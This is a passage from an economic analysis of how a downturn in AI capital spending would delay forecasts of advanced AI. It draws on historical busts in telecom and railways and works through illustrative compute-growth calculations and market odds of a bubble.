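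Transformer notes that Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg the final say over spending, though he can't ignore the share price entirely. In 2023 he responded to it with cuts, but Meta was still very profitable, and nobody could force it to cut further. This is the most relevant precedent for a hyperscaler, although it covers only one company in one short downturn.

### The busts side by side

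| Case | Peak year | Lowest year | Fall | Passed its old peak | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadband capex | $118.1 billion (2000) | $57.0 billion (2003) | 52% | Not by 2024 | Traffic grew more slowly than companies expected |
| US communication equipment | $123.3 billion (2000) | $82.2 billion (2003) | 33% | 2015 | As above |
| British railways, first boom | £11.0 million (1839) | £4.8 million (1843) | 56% | 1845 | Financial panic and depression |
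| British railways, second boom | £43.9 million (1847) | £9.0 million (1856) | 80% | After 1860 | Too little revenue per mile |
| AI research, first winter | about 1973 | unknown | unknown | about 1980 | Results fell short of promises |
| AI research, second winter | about 1987 | unknown | unknown | about 1993 | Lisp machine market collapsed |
| Meta's capex | $32 billion (2022) | $28 billion (2023) | 12% | 2024 | Falling share price and weak revenue |

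The last date for each of the two winters is its conventional end, not a measured return to the old level of funding.

Spending fell later than share prices. Railway shares began to fall in 1845, two years before railway investment peaked. US technology shares peaked in March 2000, but broadband capex fell only 6% in 2001 before dropping 35% in 2002. Meta's shares fell throughout 2022, and its capex fell in 2023. If AI followed this pattern, any spending cuts after the share-price falls of 2026 would come in 2027 or 2028. The lack of cuts by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

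Spending that has returned to its old peak can still be far below its old growth trend. Broadband capex grew about 21% a year from 1996 to 2000, and at that pace it would have reached about $209 billion in 2003. Actual spending that year was 52% below the 2000 peak but 73% below the trend. A timeline model that extended the boom's growth rate would have missed by the full 73%, and the gap would have kept widening after spending began to recover.

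### What is different about AI in 2026

AI hardware doesn't last as long as fibre or railway track. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) contrasts AI chips, which usually lose their economic value within a few years, with the fibre that newcomers bought cheaply after the dot-com crash and used for decades. British railways were able to double their passengers in the 1850s while investment was about three-quarters below its peak. A bust as long as those in railways or telecommunications would last longer than AI developers' chips.

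Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist whom Transformer interviewed, adds that AI data centres are poor at other kinds of computing and are often far from users. One reader objected that distance hardly matters for chatbots. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin its answer. The reader is probably right, so a training site could at least serve chatbot customers, but that would not help training.

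The short life of chips would also make a slump in spending shorter. Carriers with decades' worth of spare fibre had little reason to buy more, whereas a company with too many chips has to replace them within a few years or lose capacity. Buildings and power connections last longer, so a developer could refill an existing site with new chips in about half a year, much faster than building a new one. Short-lived hardware therefore makes a long bust less likely, though more harmful to AI progress if it happens.

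The richest buyers also make a deep fall less likely. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two large carriers of the telecom boom, went bankrupt, whereas hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the hyperscalers, which may have strong balance sheets, from data-centre developers, which may struggle to get power and don't know how long their sites will stay useful. But the hyperscalers have less spare cash than they did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the largest technology companies' capex at 60% of their operating cash flow in June 2025. By late 2026 it was over 100%.

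Demand for AI has also proved more real than the demand carriers expected. In 2025 the investor Harris Kupperman estimated that the industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on that year's capex. He later raised the figure to $320 billion or more. The lower figure was over ten times the industry's revenue at the time. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $118 billion a year. This is strong evidence against the claim that customers won't pay for AI, but by then companies had committed to far more spending than the 2025 capex in Kupperman's estimate.

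The biggest reason to expect a worse outcome for AI is still that each new model has usually needed more compute than the last, whereas railways could carry more passengers on existing tracks. Transformer expects that a crash would delay artificial general intelligence if it deterred investors, and writes that almost no forecasts allow for a slowdown in investment. This is a little too strong, because the AI Futures Project allows for slower growth in compute, though not as a result of disappointing returns.

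### A range for AI

AI investment will probably not fall by 80%, as railway investment did. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capex will be about $765 billion in 2026, or roughly 2.5% of US GDP, about a third of the railways' share in 1847. Railways also needed less building once the main towns had lines, while AI companies have to keep replacing chips. A fall of 50% to 60%, like the one in telecommunications, is a more sensible upper limit, and Meta's 12% is a reasonable lower limit.

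A mixture of the two is more likely than either alone. Suppose highly profitable companies account for three-quarters of AI capex and cut it by 12%, as Meta did, while the other companies cut theirs by 60%, as the telecom carriers did. Total AI capex would then fall by 24%. The three-quarters share is a guess, and the total would fall further if the highly profitable companies also ran short of cash.

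AI capex could take as little as two years to pass its old peak, as at Meta, or as long as six, as after the first railway boom. Spending on communication structures took five. Recoveries took 14 years or more after gluts of very long-lived assets, so a recovery that slow is possible for AI but less likely. A fall of 10% to 60% would cut annual AI capex from $765 billion to between about $310 billion and $690 billion.

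Training budgets could fall further than these totals at OpenAI, Anthropic and other independent labs, because they have to pay their existing bills before they buy new compute for research. They could fall less at a rich developer that protected its research and cut other spending instead, as Meta seems to have done in 2023.

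## How many years the missing loop would add

A contraction delays advanced AI by the time developers need to make up the effective compute they lost. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so its growth is easiest to count in powers of ten. A tenfold increase is 1, a hundredfold increase is 2, and a 2.5-fold increase is about 0.40. The delay is then a simple division:

delay in years = lost growth in effective compute ÷ normal growth per year

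A developer that normally gains one power of ten a year and loses half of one would reach its target six months late.

### A two-year setback, worked through

The inputs in this example are illustrative but close to published estimates. Epoch AI found that the cost of training 45 leading models grew 2.4-fold a year up to 2024, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year.

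| What grows | Illustrative growth per year | In powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training compute | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.4-fold | 0.15 |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 10.5-fold | 1.02 |

Suppose an advanced AI system needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, or four powers of ten more. On the normal path, developers get there in 3.9 years. Suppose also that after one year disappointed investors halve spending on training compute, keep it there for two years, and then increase it 2.5-fold a year again. Compared with the normal path, the halving reduces effective compute by 0.30 powers of ten, and the two years without growth reduce it by another 0.80. The normal path gains about one power of ten a year, so the total loss of about 1.10 delays the system by about 1.1 years.

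The delay is only about half as long as the setback because chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. Spending accounts for 39% of normal growth in this example. If algorithmic progress also stopped for the two flat years, the loss would rise by 0.95, to 2.05, and the delay would be about two years.

| Time | Normal path | Spending cut | Spending cut and no algorithmic progress for two years |
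|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, just after the cut | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| After 2 years | 2.04 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| After 3 years | 3.06 | 1.97 | 1.01 |
| After 4 years | 4.08 | 2.99 | 2.03 |
| After 5 years | 5.11 | 4.01 | 3.05 |
| After 6 years | 6.13 | 5.03 | 4.08 |

A complete stop in algorithmic progress sounds too pessimistic, since researchers would still have ideas and some compute to test them. But Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms gives nearly the same delay even though progress only slows during and after the cut. In that equation, algorithms grow in proportion to experiment compute over the long run. In the example, they gain 0.88 powers of ten for each power of ten of compute (0.48 ÷ 0.54). Once growth has been back to normal for a few years, a loss of 1.10 powers of ten in compute will therefore have led to a further loss of 0.96 in algorithms, almost exactly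 the loss from the two-year stop.

The better estimate of the delay is 1.1 years if algorithmic progress comes mainly from researchers, who can keep working while budgets are tight, and two years if it comes mainly from experiments, which a lab short of money would probably cut first.

Other changes to the example matter less, or matter in predictable ways:

- Chips bought before the cut keep running, so the stock of compute falls short more gradually than spending does. Counting the whole stock, and ignoring wear, lowers the 1.1-year delay only to about 1.0, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are new.
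- Investors might return with more enthusiasm than before. If spending grew fourfold a year after the pause, the delay would shrink to about nine months.
- If AI sped up research so much that algorithms improved tenfold a year, with or without the money, the delay would also be about nine months.
- A cut the size of Meta's, 12% for one year, would cost about five months. A 52% fall over three years, like that in US broadband, would cost about a year and a half even if spending then returned to its old growth rate.

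### With current growth rates

Spending has recently grown more than 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a data insight from November puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year (0.7 powers of ten) and growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year (0.4 powers of ten).

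The next table applies the same setback to these rates, on the assumption that each year chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. For the frontier-training and chip-sales rows, spending growth is the rate divided by 1.3.

| Growth rate used | Spending growth per year | Effective compute, powers of ten per year | Delay if algorithms keep improving | Delay if algorithms stop for two years |
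|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 2.5-fold | 1.02 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Frontier training compute | 3.8-fold | 1.24 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 1.26 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 1.14 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| All AI chips sold | 1.9-fold | 0.94 | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |

The estimated delay barely depends on how fast training compute grows. Faster growth puts developers further behind in each flat year, but it also lets them catch up sooner. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, and both ends give a delay of between 1.1 and 1.2 years.

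The speed of algorithmic progress is a much larger source of uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues' interval for it runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the cut doesn't affect algorithms, the delay is about a year and a half at the twofold pace and about eight months at the 37-fold pace.

The Anthropic and OpenAI rows are the weakest evidence about training spending, because their figures include compute used to serve customers. A developer could cut research and still report rising compute spending if its sales were growing.

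### If spending never regains its old pace

A two-year pause delays a target by the same amount however distant the target is, as long as developers reach it after the pause. The delay from a permanent slowdown grows with every year that passes, and a small but lasting drop in investors' willingness to fund developers is enough to cause one.

Two published projections suggest how slow growth might become. In Epoch AI's essay on lead times, a developer's compute grows from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion around 2035, an average of about 1.5-fold a year. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs baseline in which AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. The Goldman figure covers the whole industry, and leading developers could outgrow it for some years by taking a larger share of the compute. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*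 (2026) projects that capex at the four largest hyperscalers will rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to nearly $1 trillion in 2027, or about 40%.

Applying these rates from the end of the first year in the illustrative example gives the following delays for a target four powers of ten away.

| Spending growth after the first year | Delay if algorithms keep their pace | Delay if algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
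|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 0.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 16% a year | 1.4 years | 4.6 years |
| None | 1.9 years | 7.9 years |

The last column follows Whitfill and colleagues in treating algorithmic progress as if it slowed as soon as compute growth did. Solving their equation year by year, with ideas getting harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 1), shortens those delays by about a fifth to a quarter, but they are still long. This is how the same researchers could get a seven-year delay from OpenAI's projected spending, even though that spending never falls.

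Disappointing returns would cause only part of such a slowdown. Epoch AI's path slows because large projects take longer to build, and the Goldman baseline assumes no bust. A contraction would also add less delay to a forecast that already includes slower growth. If spending were going to grow only 50% a year, the original two-year setback would add about 0.8 years instead of 1.1.

### Why near dates hardly move

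A cut would not delay near-term targets, because the compute already on order would still arrive. If the setback in the example began after one year and took another 18 months to affect compute, it would not delay a target that developers reach within two and a half years.

| Target, in powers of ten | Normal wait | Delay if compute falls after 1 year | Delay if compute falls after 2.5 years | Delay if spending growth drops to 50% a year after 1 year |
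|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | none | none | none |
| 2 | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | none | 0.3 years |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 4 | 3.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 8 | 7.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at their normal pace.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder is mid-2028. If Anthropic dropped an order in December 2026, that would reduce its compute for at most about the last half-year before then.

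Labs can also keep near-term forecasts on schedule for a while by shifting compute from experiments into their largest training runs. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so OpenAI could make them at most ten times larger this way. That equals 1.4 years of growth at the usual fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of a year or two. Getting the full increase would mean stopping every experiment, which would hurt the following generation of models, so some of the time gained by 2028 would be lost by 2031.

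### Mean and median

A contraction might not happen, so a forecaster should multiply the delay by its probability. If we assume, again for illustration, a 30% chance of the two-year setback, the mean arrival date moves later by 0.3 × 1.1 ≈ 0.3 years (about four months) if algorithms keep improving and 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 years (about seven months) if they don't.

Most published forecasts give medians, partly because a mean isn't meaningful if the AI system might never arrive. A contraction changes the median only if it pushes some arrivals from before the median to after it. Delaying arrivals that were already later than the median raises the mean but not the median.

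This example uses 100 equally likely futures, with advanced AI arriving in ten of them in each year from 2028 to 2037. The median arrival date is the end of 2032. In each row of the next table, contractions delay arrival by two years in 30 of the 100 futures, so the mean arrival date is always about seven months later than it would be without them.

| Where contractions strike | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median |
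|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 futures, whatever the arrival year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1 in 10 with arrival by 2032, 5 in 10 with later arrival | 7 months | 4 months |
| None with arrival by 2032, 6 in 10 with later arrival | 7 months | none |
| 5 in 10 with arrival by 2032, 1 in 10 with later arrival | 7 months | 9 months |

So the effect on a median depends on whether the futures that suffer a contraction were already late. Many of them probably were. Weak technology and weak funding tend to come together, as when OpenAI's revenue stalled after the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Even when the technology is fine, a longer wait for advanced AI leaves more time for a contraction. If there were a 5% chance of one each year, the chance would be about 10% over a two-year wait and 40% over a ten-year wait. Existing orders would further reduce the risk during the two-year wait.

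However, funding can fall even when the technology works. Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, takes it as clear that AI works and sees US politics as the trigger for a crash, because voters in several states backed limits on data centres in November 2026. Martin also cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that more than half of investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. Trouble at one firm can therefore cut funding for another whose models are doing well.

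A fast boom might make a contraction more likely. Wang and Chen cite research which found that steep price rises in an industry predict a higher chance of a crash, though not necessarily lower average returns. If developers came close to advanced AI early by borrowing heavily, some of the earliest arrival dates would be the most exposed to a contraction, as in the last row of the table. This is possible, but existing orders help protect early dates. A median shift of about half the mean shift seems a reasonable guess, or two to four months in the 30% example.

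### The good surprises that models also leave out

A model with a fixed spending path also leaves out good news, and there was plenty of it in the year of the credit squeeze. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew even faster than the tenfold yearly growth Amodei had described.

Anthropic quickly spent the extra money on compute. It spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter than it had on compute in the whole first half of the year. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth in compute at Anthropic and OpenAI to their rapidly growing revenue and funding. A forecast that fixed Anthropic's spending in advance, based on the company's own cautious plans, would have been too low.

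If a good surprise raised spending growth in the example from 2.5-fold to fourfold a year for two years, starting after the first year, developers would gain 0.41 powers of ten and reach the target about five months early. If this surprise and the contraction each had a 30% chance, the good surprise would bring the mean date forward by about a month and a half and the contraction would push it back by about four months, leaving a net bias of two to three months.

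Good surprises probably can't fully offset bad ones, because supply limits how fast spending can buy more compute. To cancel the loss of 1.10 powers of ten, spending would have to double at once and then grow 6.25-fold a year for two years. That is a 78-fold increase by the third year, while the computing power of all chips sold grows only 2.5-fold a year. One developer could grow its compute faster than that by outbidding others, but the whole industry couldn't. Investors face no similar limit on how fast they can stop spending, apart from the contracts they have already signed.

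In a model like Davidson's, success already speeds up spending, so subtracting the good surprises again would count them twice. Adding the missing contractions to such a model would shift its forecast by the full four to seven months.

### Published odds of an AI downturn

The 30% in these examples is an assumption, and none of the published figures that look like a probability of a downturn can replace it.

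The most quoted figure comes from Bank of America's survey of fund managers, in which 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that the share was 30% in October. The 52% is the share of managers who expected a cut, not the probability of one. If every manager thought there was a 55% chance of a cut, the survey might show 100%. The question was also about capex, not training budgets, and a small cut announced by one company could count even if total capex kept growing.

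Only 3% of the same managers (169 answered) predicted a recession, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. Morgan Stanley thought the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*, so professional opinion was divided.

Prediction markets do give probabilities, because traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. On October 10, within days of the peak in AI shares, the price on the Polymarket exchange implied a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). In early June the chance had been 21%, according to ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*. Much of the drop came from having less of the year left. With a constant daily risk, a 21% chance over the 211 days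 left in June would have become about 9% over the 82 days left in October.

The contract's definition of a burst bubble is a bigger problem. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* gives the rules, under which at least three of a list of events must happen within 90 days:

- Nvidia's share price closes 50% below its record.
- A fund of chip shares closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
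- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- Renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1 or less for five days in a row.

The rules listed in Polymarket Explorer's *AI bubble burst by...?* also include a 50% fall in the shares of a supplier such as ASML or Broadcom. By the start of December the main index of chip shares was 45% below its peak and Nvidia was nearly 40% below, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026). Share prices alone could therefore decide the bet while training budgets kept growing. A developer could also halve its training budget without triggering any of the events in the rules.

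Market odds can also change quickly. Protos' *Jensen Huang’s exit caps a year of wrecked Nvidia predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket's odds of Nvidia ending 2026 as the world's most valuable company fell from 89% on October 6 to 11% about six weeks later. A forecaster who had used a probability like that in a timeline model would have had to redo the forecast within weeks.

A private bet comes closer to measuring weak returns. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on an AI crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of one in six. They define a crash as at least two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion. By late 2026 Anthropic was earning more than $400 million every three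 days. These thresholds would catch a collapse but miss the kind of shortfall that would worry a lender in 2026. A bet between two people is also weak evidence for a probability.

Grotteria and Othen (2026) give the highest figure, a 97% probability of an AI financial bubble, in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. They used language models to score almost 800,000 Economist articles published over 170 years. The 97% doesn't indicate when the bubble would end or how much investment would fall. More usefully, the study found that the articles overstated the risk of a major market collapse. On average, they implied a 20% chance of one within six months, but collapses followed about 5.7% of the time.

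The 5.7% can serve as a rough check on the 30%. If each half-year carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one market collapse in four years would be about 37%. But collapses tend to cluster, some would not reduce AI spending, and a shortfall at AI companies could cut training without a wider crash. So the 37% doesn't confirm the 30%, but it suggests that 30% is a sensible order of magnitude. A range of 10% to 50% seems wide enough to cover what these sources can support.

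### When the bias is nil, months or years

The next table multiplies that range by four of the delays from the example, assuming a target four powers of ten away. Each entry is the shift in the mean date, with no allowance for good surprises.

| Type of setback | Delay if it happens | 10% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending halves for two years, algorithms keep improving | 1.1 years | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
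| Spending halves for two years, algorithms stop for as long | 2.0 years | 2 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Spending growth falls to 16% a year for good, algorithms keep their pace | 1.4 years | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Spending growth falls to 16% a year for good, algorithms slow with compute | 4.6 years | 6 months | 17 months | 28 months |

Omitting the loop causes almost no bias when the forecast date is within about 18 months, because that date depends on compute already on order. It also causes none in a forecast that states it assumes uninterrupted funding, as long as readers treat the forecast as conditional on that assumption. A forecast with a fixed spending path could also be unbiased if the forecaster set the path low enough to allow for bad years, or if good surprises were as large and as likely as bad ones.

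Leaving out a temporary contraction biases a forecast by months over nearly the whole range of inputs. The bias would reach a year only if the contraction had a 50% chance of happening and also stopped algorithmic progress. The shift in a median date would usually be smaller.

Leaving out the loop makes a forecast years too early only if the spending slowdown lasts, algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute, and the target is distant enough for the lost growth to accumulate. The forecast must also have assumed that the old growth rate would continue, since one that assumed slower growth would already include much of the delay. The forecasts most at risk are those with dates in the mid-2030s and a spending path copied from the boom.
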